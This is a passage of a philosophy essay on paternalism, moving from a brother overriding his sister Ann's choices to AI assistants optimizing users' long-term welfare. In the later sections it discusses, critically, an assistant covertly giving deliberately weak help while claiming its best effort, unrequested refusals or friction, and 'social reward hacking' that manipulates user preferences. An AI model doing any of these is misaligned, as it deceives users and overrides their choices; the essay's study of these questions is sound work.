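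Steuwer explains the innocent case by what he calls the unity of the individual. If we act purely as a trustee of someone's interests and affect nobody else, there is only one person's claim to consider, and she has no reason to object to a justification based on her interests. But he adds that the justification must be sensitive to her values, so that it doesn't impede her ability to govern her own life. This condition may change very little for a small child, but it matters a great deal for Ann, because she had already decided to go on holiday.

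It doesn't help much if the brother is the better judge. In *Identity Threat*, Tina substitutes her own judgment for Ursula's about Ursula's education. Ursula may admit that Tina is better at choosing where to study, but probably not that this entitles Tina to guide choices that mainly concern Ursula. She has grounds for resentment even though Tina means well. Her objection has nothing to do with sacrificing one person for another, so if it is a good one, the hidden premise is false.

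### Rawls on acting for someone else

Rawls's passage on utilitarianism doesn't support the inference either, since it covers only what a person is "free to" do with his own losses and gains. Ann is free to give away her books, but it doesn't follow that her brother may do so. When Rawls writes that "We may impose a sacrifice on ourselves", the word "we" is slightly ambiguous. He means that each of us may impose a sacrifice on himself or herself. But when a family says that "we" have decided to save the holiday money, the person who has to stay at home may not be one of those who decided.

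That passage doesn't forbid others to act for Ann, though. Rawls takes up the question much later, in his chapter on equal liberty, and answers it by asking what people would agree to in the original position. The parties there assume they can normally manage their own affairs. But they know they might be children, whose powers have not yet developed, or that an injury or mental disturbance might leave them unable to decide for their own good. They also know they may have irrational inclinations. So they insure themselves by authorizing other people, in such cases, to act for them as they would act for themselves if they were rational, and to override their present wishes if necessary.

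The authorization holds only when the person's reason and will have evidently failed or are absent. Those who intervene must follow what they know of her settled preferences and more permanent aims, so far as these aren't irrational. If they don't know them, they should go by primary goods, the things Rawls supposed every rational person wants whatever else she wants. The chief ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. They must also be able to argue that, once her rational powers develop or return, she will accept their decision and agree that they did the best thing for her.

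For example, a stranger who has to look after Ann's affairs while she is unconscious can keep her money safe without knowing whether she wants to be a dancer or a teacher, because she will presumably need it either way. Her brother, who knows more about her, should use that knowledge. *Paternalism* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, explains the permission itself partly by the parties' wish to guarantee everyone the primary social goods that people need to develop and exercise their moral powers. For Rawls, these powers are a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good.

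The brother who cancels his healthy adult sister's holiday seems to fail the first condition. He can show that the pension would bring her more welfare, but not that her reason has evidently failed.

Rawls's theory of rationality complicates this. If Ann prefers the holiday only because it comes sooner, she is making a mistake by his standard, and her brother can say that he is protecting her from an irrational inclination. But almost everyone has such inclinations, and if each one allowed others to step in, we would all live under supervision. Rawls says that others may step in only when we *cannot* look after our own good, and people who sometimes choose badly usually still can. Yet he also says that the parties would accept penalties that give them a motive to avoid foolish actions, and measures to undo the results of imprudence. That sounds like protection for ordinary adults, and it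 might well cover a compulsory pension.

Perhaps the difference is that penalties and pensions belong to general schemes. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, which Rawls cites in this discussion, gives examples of laws with paternalistic grounds, including limits on interest rates and the refusal of courts to uphold a contract for perpetual servitude. A limit on interest could prevent Ann from gaining 3 units now and losing 5 later. We can imagine people agreeing to such a rule in advance as a kind of insurance, knowing that it will apply to everyone. It is much harder to imagine them agreeing that relatives may cancel each other's holidays whenever the gains would exceed the losses.

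Ann never actually agreed to this. Rawls's general answer to that worry is that the original position combines conditions that we already accept, or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept. Someone might still doubt that an imaginary agreement can authorize anything. But even if it can, the authorization depends on what Ann would want protection from if she were planning for her own possible weakness, so a higher lifetime total does not authorize the trade.

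### Why later agreement isn't enough

The brother may expect Ann to thank him when she is old. Rawls thought this kind of later agreement mattered, but he used an example to show that it isn't sufficient. Imagine two people in full possession of their reason and will who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view. Suppose that if someone imposed the process on them against their wishes, both would come to hold their new beliefs conscientiously, and nothing about their new condition would be open to rational criticism. Rawls says that we still aren't permitted to impose it.

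The example works partly because the conversion goes in both directions. If sincere agreement afterwards were enough to justify a conversion, it would justify moving each person to the other's religion and then moving them back the following year. We can't use the agreement to choose between these conversions, because either would produce it. Similarly, if Ann's brother wears her down until she cares about nothing but security, her gratitude in old age will show that he succeeded in changing her, but not that he was right to do it.

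Some later agreement is less suspect. A grown woman may be glad that her parents took her to the dentist when she was six, because she now understands what they were protecting her from. At six her reason was undeveloped, and healthy teeth are useful for almost any plan she might later form. The conversion case lacks roughly these features, which Rawls's other two conditions require. He said that paternalistic principles protect us against our own irrationality and must not license "assaults on one's convictions and character" merely because consent will probably follow.

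Feinberg, the American philosopher whom Arneson criticizes, gave later agreement even less importance. He opposed hard paternalism, which protects competent adults from the consequences of even their fully voluntary choices. He accepted soft paternalism, which intervenes only when a choice isn't voluntary enough. As Arneson explains, the decisive question is then whether Ann's choice is voluntary enough when she makes it. Suppose young adults start smoking because it suits their image of themselves, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough, nobody else has the authority to stop them on the grounds that they are likely to regret it. On this view, the person today is the rightful caretaker of her own future interests, which Arneson says makes her future self subordinate to her present one.

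Rawls can reconcile this with his belief that all the times of a life matter equally by saying that equal concern is a standard for how Ann should decide and doesn't settle who should decide. Under Rawls's principle of responsibility to self, her older self may have a legitimate complaint against her younger self, but that doesn't give her brother the right to act on it in advance.

Rawls's conditions are less helpful when someone has permanently lost the ability to reason. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) discusses people who, because of advanced dementia, no longer care about things that used to matter to them. Should those who decide for them consider their former values or follow their present outlook? Ordinarily we don't consult what people *used* to care about when we work out what is best for them. Suppose that Ann saved all her life, and now takes no interest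 in money but loves being driven to the seaside. Asking what she would accept if she recovered seems to favour her old values, since she would presumably be careful with money again. But she will not recover. If her brother cancels the trips to preserve her savings, she loses something she loves and will never regain the values that would have led her to approve.

### What the explanations allow

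Compensation, authorship, unity and the absence of competing claims all seemed to explain why Ann may go to the dentist. How free her brother is to make that trade for her depends greatly on which explanation is right.

The compensation explanation gives him the most freedom. If a trade is innocent because Ann gets back more than she loses, it doesn't matter who makes it, whether that person cares about her, or whether she likes it. If a burglar steals her television and she sleeps so much better without it that she ends up 2 units ahead, then on this explanation alone she has no complaint left. Her brother could also take 3 units from her whenever he could return 3.1, even if he ended up making most of her decisions. We could add that compensation counts only if she is willing to accept it, as Nozick does for trading partners, but then her willingness would be most of what makes the trade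 innocent.

Authorship allows him to do almost nothing unless Ann authorizes it, but with her authorization it can allow a great deal. For example, she might ask him to drive her to the dentist on Tuesday and to ignore any excuses she makes when he arrives. Feinberg thought that people can give up or transfer nearly all their rights over their own lives, even for the distant future, so an earlier choice can sometimes bind a later one.

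This explanation also permits him to stop her from doing what she isn't really choosing to do. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him. Yet The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* notes that he would let us use force to keep someone from crossing an unsafe bridge. If the man doesn't know about the danger, he hasn't chosen to fall into the river. Feinberg treated ignorance the same way, and held that the graver and less reversible the harm a choice risks, the more fully voluntary the choice must be. But it is hard to say how voluntary is enough. Arneson describes someone who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road, and who likes being the sort of person who does such things. His decision may still be very much his own even though it is badly considered.

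The brother might also leave the decision to Ann but lie to her. If he tells her that her bad tooth could kill her, she will book the appointment herself. He has still arranged for her to act on his assessment of what matters, much as he did when he cancelled the holiday, even though he hasn't forced her. Anyone who values authorship should object to both the lie and the cancellation.

Unity permits the brother to help with Ann's own plan, but it gives him much less room than compensation does. Raising the sum of her welfare isn't enough if he does it by making her abandon her half-written book. To preserve the unity of her life, an outsider has to begin with what she is trying to do. Steuwer reports Perry's view that a person can integrate her different interests by making them serve one overarching end. But if I treat someone else's interests only as means to *my* ends, I treat that person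 as a mere means. So the brother may arrange quiet mornings for Ann to write in, if she wants to finish the book. He would have less justification for making her finish it because he thought she would be proud of it one day.

Even when he follows Ann's plan faithfully, unity doesn't show that he may enforce it. Suppose she wants to finish the book but keeps watching television, so he hides the remote control. That serves her plan, but an adult might reasonably resent it. A plan may also lose some of its value if someone else carries it out. If Ann wanted to write a book, she wouldn't get what she wanted if he wrote it for her.

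The absence of competing claims removes only the objection that somebody else will lose out. It provides no positive reason to override Ann. Her brother's intervention also brings a second person into the case. Although the loss and the gain both fall within Ann's life, he is imposing the trade on her, and she may demand a justification from him that she would never need to give herself. The welfare levels are the same whether Ann makes the trade or her brother forces it on her. Steuwer argues that a theory that looks only at those levels misses this sort of relation between people, such as whether someone is a trustee, a friend or a person who has made a promise.

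Nozick's remarks about paternalism suggest where to look for the missing objection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says that to derive a ban on using force for a person's own benefit, we must focus on the fact that each individual has "his own life to lead". The fact that Ann and Ben are different people is enough to explain why his gain doesn't make up for her loss. But to explain why her brother should leave her alone, we also need the idea that a life is something the person herself directs.

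Nozick also compares people with nations. He thinks the case against aggression is stronger for individuals, because a nation, unlike a person, contains individuals whom outsiders might legitimately protect. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of later selves might disagree. If Ann at seventy is only weakly connected to Ann today, perhaps her brother is protecting the older woman from the younger one, as he might protect a neighbour. But this defence gives up the second premise of the licence inference. The more the two Anns are like different people, the less he can say that the young one is compensated when the old one benefits. He would have to show that he is treating them fairly, not just that 5 is more than 3.

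### Managing another person's life

Rawls objected that utilitarians treat questions of justice as questions of efficient administration. According to Steuwer, he developed this criticism in a 1963 essay. Does an outsider who tries to maximize Ann's lifetime welfare make the same mistake within one life?

Ann's brother does not repeat everything the legislator does, because there is only one Ann and he isn't fusing her with anybody else. But he treats the years of her life as the legislator treats people, as so many lines along which to allocate benefits and burdens. The business owner and the shopper in Rawls's comparison are at least managing their own affairs, whereas the brother is interfering in Ann's.

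If, as Rawls thought, Ann herself must decide how important her various aims are, there may also be no total for her brother to maximize until she has decided. He can estimate what she would decide or use his own view of what matters, but neither is a measurement. This isn't a problem for a hedonist who believes that pleasures have definite sizes, and it is less of a problem for toothache than for a choice of career.

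A welfarist, who thinks that only people's welfare ultimately matters, can reply that a competent administrator would usually leave Ann alone. The encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* describes some of Mill's practical reasons for leaving people alone. He thought that people know their own interests best and care most about them, that making one's own choices develops one's character, and that everyone benefits from experiments in living. *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism* (2014) applies similar reasoning within a person. Cultural diversity causes conflict, but it also lets people experiment, divide their labour and learn from one another. The paper argues that multiplicity, which we can think of as having several sides or selves, has many of the same costs and benefits for an individual. If so, an outsider who imposed a single scheme on Ann's life could easily reduce the total welfare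 he was trying to increase.

These are reasons to expect the brother to miscalculate. If he calculates correctly, the welfarist needs Arneson's bolder answer. Arneson accepts that autonomy is a key part of a good life, and that people who are ordered about don't live well. But he thinks autonomy's value is finite. A seat belt law interferes very slightly with people's control over their lives, whereas a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice interferes enormously. If the interference is slight and the person has a great deal to gain, Arneson considers it fanatical to insist on her right whatever the consequences.

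We can express the disagreement with one more number. Let *r* be the weight of Ann's claim to decide for herself, over and above anything that deciding contributes to her welfare. Her brother may make the trade only if

5 − 3 > *r*.

The licence inference assumes that *r* is zero. If Ann's right is absolute, no gain is ever large enough. In between, *r* might be small for a seat belt and large for a career, and the brother might have to leave her alone when he could gain her 2 units but not when he could gain her 200. (No one has a scale for measuring this, but the inequality shows what each side has to defend.)

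Arneson's best examples count against an absolute right. In one, a young man wants to kill himself over a disappointment that he knows he would get over. Arneson stipulates that he is neither ill nor deceived, only immature and self-indulgent. Most people would want someone to stop him, even if his choice is voluntary enough to meet Feinberg's standard. But this shows only that the right can give way when a whole life is at stake. A welfarist who wants to set *r* at zero needs a different argument, because someone can agree that the young man should be stopped and still think that Ann's brother should not have interfered with her holiday.

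Arneson also argues for paternalism on grounds of fairness. Some people, through no fault of their own, are much worse at making choices than others. Perfectly good choosers would gain very little from paternalistic laws, but poor choosers, who also tend to be worse off, could gain a great deal over a lifetime. If benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, the case for interference is stronger. Arneson suspects that opposition to paternalism is an ideology of the good choosers.

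This charge is awkward for anyone who gives authorship a lot of weight. One can answer that it assumes intelligent and well-meaning interference, when the people who interfere may choose badly themselves. Ann's brother may be no wiser about money than she is. But Rawls's conditions do leave a gap, because they protect only people whose reason has evidently failed, and perhaps people who would accept a general scheme against their own folly. Someone competent but habitually unwise would get a fair share of primary goods and be largely free to waste it.

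## AI assistants and the user's later good

Ann's brother can cancel one holiday, but a company can make the same kind of trade for millions of people at once by changing how its AI assistant responds to them.

People ask assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to draft emails, give advice and help with homework. Developers train these systems partly by having raters compare possible answers, then making answers like the preferred ones more likely. Since raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, this method favours answers that please people at the time. A developer could instead train an assistant to aim at how the user will be doing in a year, even if that sometimes annoys the user today. If the developer's only defence were that the user who is annoyed now is the same one who benefits later, it would be relying on the licence inference, with a company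 in the brother's place.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and take care over their work and the people it affects. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach and says it means "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good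 judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

What Ann asks for tonight may conflict with what she cares about over her whole life, and telling an assistant to be faithful to her intentions doesn't settle which to follow. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, will fail people in the cases they didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse." OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, someone might later regret sending an angry email, or realize that the harder choice fits their deeper commitments better. The model can raise such points, but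 it shouldn't treat a prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

This is close to Rawls's idea of the plan a person would choose with full information and careful thought, but OpenAI uses it only to work out what is worth mentioning and leaves the choice to the user. Ann's brother, by contrast, inferred what he was entitled to do directly from what would be best for her.

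In Mowshowitz's summary, the AI should warn people that they are making a mistake and then let them make it. He likes much of the document but complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably an easy case too, because a reminder takes a few seconds and the user can still send it.

Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document that explains the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have and, according to the company, directly shapes Claude's training. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, while avoiding paternalism. Reliance on Claude is treated as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks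 for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

If Ann has said she wants to improve, Claude can base its response on her own words. Otherwise, Claude has to estimate what she *would* endorse, which puts it in a position more like her brother's, except that he has known her for years.

Both companies admit that they are describing an aim. Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

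### Helping the person the user wants to become

The idea that an assistant's help should be tied to a person's longer-term aims is older than these documents. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) described beneficial AI systems as ones that help people advance their life plans while upholding their rights. They counted unjustified paternalism among the ways such systems can fail.

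In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticize training on immediate approval, arguing that what users prefer in the moment is a poor guide to what will benefit them over time. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also point out that people who use AI to cover gaps in their skills can feel competent without having learned anything. But they don't think the effect is always bad, because carefully designed systems that give learners suitable support seem able to help them develop.

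Some of these harms come from a series of answers rather than any single one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to say once. Hearing it for weeks can delay the user's honest look at the situation, although a rater who saw only one of the answers might approve of it. Rawls denied that we can value each period of a life separately and then add up the results. Training an assistant by scoring each answer by itself involves a similar mistake about conversations.

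In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe a conflict between a user's present and future selves. They ask whether an AI system should cater to what people want now or challenge them if this would benefit them in the long run, and how much later well-being should count. They suggest that developers could build in friction (small barriers that discourage people from using AI for everything) so that users don't lose their own abilities. An assistant might also use evidence and sound argument to help someone change their behaviour, "if this is sought by the user."

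That last condition is crucial, and Kirk and colleagues apply it more clearly to persuasion than to friction. If Ann asks for an assistant that makes her attempt a problem before helping, the delay is part of the service she wanted. If a company adds the delay without asking her, it does what her brother did when he hid the remote control so she would finish her book.

Anderson and colleagues make the user's consent central to their proposal. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode, optimized for long-term well-being, that people can choose to switch on. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does the task, a collaborator thinks it through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user can overrule it, change the goal or switch modes.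 Optimizing for immediate preference would often remain reasonable for summarizing documents or writing code.

They support this by comparing assistants to parents, therapists and mentors, who earn our trust by being willing to tell us things we don't want to hear. But the parent in their example refuses a child's requests for candy, and a small child can't yet judge what is good for her. A mentor has authority mostly because the protégé asked for advice and can ignore it. An assistant for adults is more like the mentor, and the proposal is attractive because of features that a parent doesn't offer.

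*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes consented guidance from "technocratic imposition". In the first, users ask a system to help them act in keeping with their own deeper goals, while in the second, somebody else defines or enforces those goals for them. Some people may want a system that just follows instructions, but others must be able to choose one that supports their development.

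They are less definite about who has the standing to say what flourishing is. They mention individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions, or some combination, and also ask what procedures should produce such judgments. Philosophers can reasonably leave this open, but a company that trains an assistant can't, because its choice of which answers to reward will favour some views of the good life over others, even if it never writes down a theory. Consent only partly solves this problem, since users can choose only among the modes a company has built. Anderson and colleagues also admit that an opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen layout can still steer people.

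### An essay due tomorrow

Suppose that Ann is nineteen and has an essay due in the morning. At eleven at night she asks an assistant to write it for her. If she wrote it herself with some coaching, she would lose 3 units of welfare tonight, mostly through lost sleep, and gain 5 over the next few years from being a better writer. To keep the case within one life, imagine that her course allows students to hand in such essays. (If it doesn't, her teacher and her classmates may have complaints of their own.)

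Rawls allowed other people to override someone for her own good only if her reason had evidently failed, if they followed her settled aims as far as they knew them, and if she could accept their decision once she recovered. Ann is tired and perhaps short-sighted, but nothing suggests that her reason has failed. A response that overrides her therefore fails the first condition, however good its effects. It is harder to say which responses override her.

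The assistant could write the essay for Ann. She would then reverse the 3-for-5 trade, gaining 3 tonight and losing 5 later. Sidgwick would call this imprudent, but nobody has interfered with her, so Rawls's conditions don't apply. One might still criticize the assistant's developer for a lack of care. If Ann hasn't noticed that she is about to finish her degree without learning to write, an assistant that never mentioned it would be helping her poorly.

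The assistant could write Ann's essay and add one sentence about the downside of not writing it herself. This closely fits the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and it seems the best response if the assistant knows nothing else about her. It deals with ignorance as Mill would have with the man at the unsafe bridge, except that nobody has to stop Ann while telling her. The sentence has to be accurate, though. If the assistant warned her without evidence that students who do this usually fail their degrees, she might well write the essay herself, but she would be reacting to a false threat. Even a useful warning would become nagging if the assistant were still repeating it by the tenth essay.

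The assistant could also ask whether she wants a finished essay or help with writing one. This is sensible when a request is unclear, but hers is clear, so the question would mainly remind her that she has another option. One such question takes her very little effort to answer. A series of questions about her goals, her feelings and her plan for the semester would amount to a refusal, because she would eventually give up.

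Now suppose that in September Ann set the assistant to act as a coach. How it should respond tonight depends largely on what she meant. She may have been setting a default that was open to exceptions, in which case tonight's clear request replaces it. But if she said, "Don't write my essays for me, even if I beg you to in the middle of the night," she was planning for this situation, and an assistant that gives in at once ignores the only instruction she gave about it.

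Anderson and colleagues would let Ann override the coach, which protects her from a rule she has outgrown but makes the rule nearly useless on the night she wanted it for. Mowshowitz says the revised Spec tells the model to use a person's history without letting it override the details of a request, which also seems to favour what Ann wants tonight. Rawls's conditions don't settle the matter, because they concern when others may act for people who can't look after themselves. Ann is more like someone who asks a friend to ignore her excuses on the day of a dental appointment. One compromise is to let her decide in September how hard the rule should be to cancel. She might choose a one-night delay, so that she can always leave the coaching mode but not in time for this essay. She could still open a different assistant in another window, so the rule would restrain her only as much as she was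 willing to accept.

A similar point applies to an assistant that openly declines to write Ann's essay and offers to help her plan it. The brother took away a holiday that was already Ann's, while a tutor who won't write her essay only fails to give her something. A friend could refuse for the same reason without wronging her. But unlike a friend, the assistant has the job of helping users with what they ask for, and the company behind it may be refusing everybody. If Ann pays for the service and every competing service has the same policy, even a polite refusal starts to look like a rule she has to live under.

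The worst response is to write a deliberately weak essay and present it as the assistant's best work, in the hope that Ann will rely on it less. Suppose this works, and Ann gets a bad mark, decides that AI is no use for essays, learns to write and ends up 2 units ahead. The assistant has still overridden her choice while pretending to carry it out. Her reason hadn't failed, so the first condition isn't met. Later acceptance can't justify the decision either, because she can't accept or reject a decision she never finds out about. OpenAI's Spec would also count against this response, since, according to Newsroom America's summary, honesty includes being truthful about what the model does.

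Covert bad help also takes away Ann's chance to respond. If the assistant refuses openly, she can argue, go elsewhere or do the work herself, but if it deceives her, she hands in the essay thinking it is good. This response is the most like the brother's lie about the tooth, and it would still be a lie even if Ann gained more from it later.

### How good are the predictions?

So far the essay case has assumed that coaching will bring Ann 5 units later. Nobody at the company could know this, and the evidence from education is mixed.

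Denton and colleagues report that tutoring software from before generative AI improved learning. Without suitable support, however, using generative AI can harm students' learning and their awareness of how well they understand. Many students are still developing the ability to judge when to rely on AI, and relying on it may weaken that ability.

So a developer can't predict how coaching will affect Ann just from knowing that its product is a tutor. A tool that makes her attempt a paragraph before commenting on it might teach her to write, while one that keeps suggesting better sentences might leave her with a good essay and no new skill. And at eleven at night, no teacher is around to notice if the coaching isn't working.

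Uncertainty changes the arithmetic. As with the dentist, paying 3 for a chance *p* of gaining 5 is worth it on average only when *p* is above 0.6. Now suppose that when coaching doesn't work it does some harm, say by discouraging her, and costs another 2 units. The expected value is then

5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) − 3 = 7*p* − 5,

and *p* has to be above about 0.71. Since the effect depends so much on the design and on the student, it is hard to be confident that *p* is above either figure.

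This isn't always a reason to trust Ann's judgment over the developer's. She may never have asked herself how much she learns from writing essays, whereas the developer could find out by following thousands of students. The obvious next step would be to tell her what it found, but a developer that believes she will ignore the finding may be tempted to act on it for her.

What the company decides to measure is also a problem. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms that recommend videos and posts moved from maximizing clicks towards maximizing "long-term value". In practice, the platforms mostly measured this by whether people kept using them, which sometimes made problems such as addiction worse. A company can sincerely aim at its users' later good and still choose a measure that suits the company. Anderson and colleagues add that the better outcome for a user may be to use the assistant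 less, which an ordinary business has little reason to reward. They propose asking willing users about regret and progress days or weeks later, with protections for privacy. This would be better than asking only whether the user liked the answer.

### Agreement that the assistant helped to produce

Asking Ann later whether she regrets being coached may not be enough to meet Rawls's third condition. Rawls denied that later acceptance justifies converting people to new beliefs against their wishes, and an assistant that talks with Ann every day might change the standards by which she will judge it.

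Kirk and colleagues describe a related danger, social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions. This serves the system's short-term objective, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. A measure of later regret could go wrong in a similar way, since an assistant can lower Ann's regret by helping her live well or by persuading her that she is living well.

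An assistant can influence a user without anyone intending it. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who keep talking to a chatbot can come to see themselves as more like it, largely without noticing. Kirk and colleagues note that studies of AI political persuasion usually look at a single exchange, so they may underestimate how far an assistant could influence someone over a long relationship. People are also more willing to take advice from those they feel close to.

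Even an assistant that is completely open about its aims could have this effect. A coach is supposed to argue that effort is worthwhile, and Ann has agreed to listen. If she says at the end of the year that she is glad she worked harder, this may be because she can see the results, but it may also be because she has spent a year with a persuasive advocate of hard work. Her consent at the start makes this much less objectionable than Rawls's conversion, but it doesn't make her satisfaction at the end good evidence that the coaching was worth it.

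The company could look for evidence that the assistant had less chance to influence. It could ask Ann in September what she hopes to achieve, then compare the results with that list rather than with what she says she values in June. It could also see how well she writes without help. Both checks are imperfect because a good education changes what people want. If a student arrives hoping for a well-paid job and leaves in love with medieval poetry, the year has failed by the goals set in September, but many people would consider it excellent.

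### One policy for a million people

The brother might be wrong about Ann, but if he is right, she gets her 5 units. A company that sets one policy for everybody can't tell each user that they will gain, even if its forecasts are perfectly accurate.

Suppose an assistant has a million users, and a new policy makes it coach them all. Under this policy, every user loses 3 units now. Later, 70 percent of them gain 5 units and the rest gain nothing.

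| | Users | Now | Later | Net for each user | Net for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 700,000 | −3 | +5 | +2 | +1,400,000 |
| Never repaid | 300,000 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −900,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | −3 | +3.5 on average | +0.5 on average | +500,000 |

Users gain half a unit on average, so the company can truthfully report that coaching improves its users' lives on average. For 700,000 people, the policy trades 3 units now for 5 later within one life. The other 300,000 lose 3 units and never get anything back. The total is positive only because other users gained more than these users lost, which was the feature of the trade with Ben that seemed to need further justification. The company meant to balance each user's present against that user's future, but it has ended up balancing some users' gains against other users' losses.

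A defender of the policy can reasonably reply that nobody knew in advance who would be unlucky. As far as anyone could tell, each user would give up 3 units for a 70 percent chance of gaining 5, so the policy had an expected value of +0.5 for *every one of them*. The company offered everyone the same favourable gamble, so it sacrificed nobody for anybody else. Ann took a similar gamble when she went to the dentist without knowing whether she would live to enjoy the better year. We accept many rules of this kind. A seat belt law imposes a small discomfort on every passenger, though most never have a crash in which the belt would protect them.

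This answers the charge that the company was using the unlucky users for the benefit of the lucky ones, provided that everyone had the same odds, which may not be true. Suppose half the users have a 90 percent chance of benefiting and the other half have a 50 percent chance. Overall, 70 percent still benefit and the average gain is still 0.5. But the expected gain is 1.5 for users in the first half and −0.5 for users in the second, so the policy was a bad bet for the second half from the beginning. Denton and colleagues suggest that students who manage their own learning well may be better able to limit the harm AI does to it, so a company shouldn't assume equal odds. If the company could find out which users are in which half but chooses not to, its ignorance is a poor excuse.

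Even with equal odds, Ann faces a real gamble, while the company can be almost certain that about 300,000 people will lose. If each user's luck is independent of the others', the number will very probably be within 1,500 of that figure. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such a policy by each person's prospects or by the losses that we know some people will suffer, as they do about the cases that Otsuka and Voorhoeve used to test balancing across chances. A company that goes by prospects can tell an unlucky user that the risk was a good one for her, but this doesn't explain who decided that she should take it.

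When the brother was certain of gaining Ann 2 units, he could act only if her claim to decide for herself weighed less than 2. For a policy with an expected gain of 0.5, that claim would have to weigh less than 0.5. Anyone who gives the claim some weight might therefore accept compulsory seat belts, which burden people very little and may save their lives, and still object to compulsory coaching.

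Letting users choose helps with both problems. Those who switch the coaching on have taken the gamble themselves, and if people have some idea of whether they respond well to being challenged, those with good odds will tend to choose it. If only the half with a 90 percent chance did so, the average gain among users of the mode would be 1.5, and nobody would face a bad bet. For this to work, the company has to tell people that the mode helps many users and leaves others worse off. A default setting is different because it also applies to everyone who never looks at the settings. Denton and colleagues ask developers to make explicit whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period, by which values, and with what distribution of benefits and harms, which an average does not show.

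It also matters whether the trades repeat. If each user goes through a hundred trades and luck is independent each time, a user comes out behind only if fewer than 60 pay off, which has about a 1 percent chance. Nearly everyone would gain over their life as a whole, and the company could again say that each user's losses had been for that user's own good. But if coaching simply doesn't suit 30 percent of people, the same people will lose every time. After a hundred trades they will be 300 units down, while the others will be 200 units up. A company that looked only at the average across all its users would see a gain of half a unit per trade in both cases.
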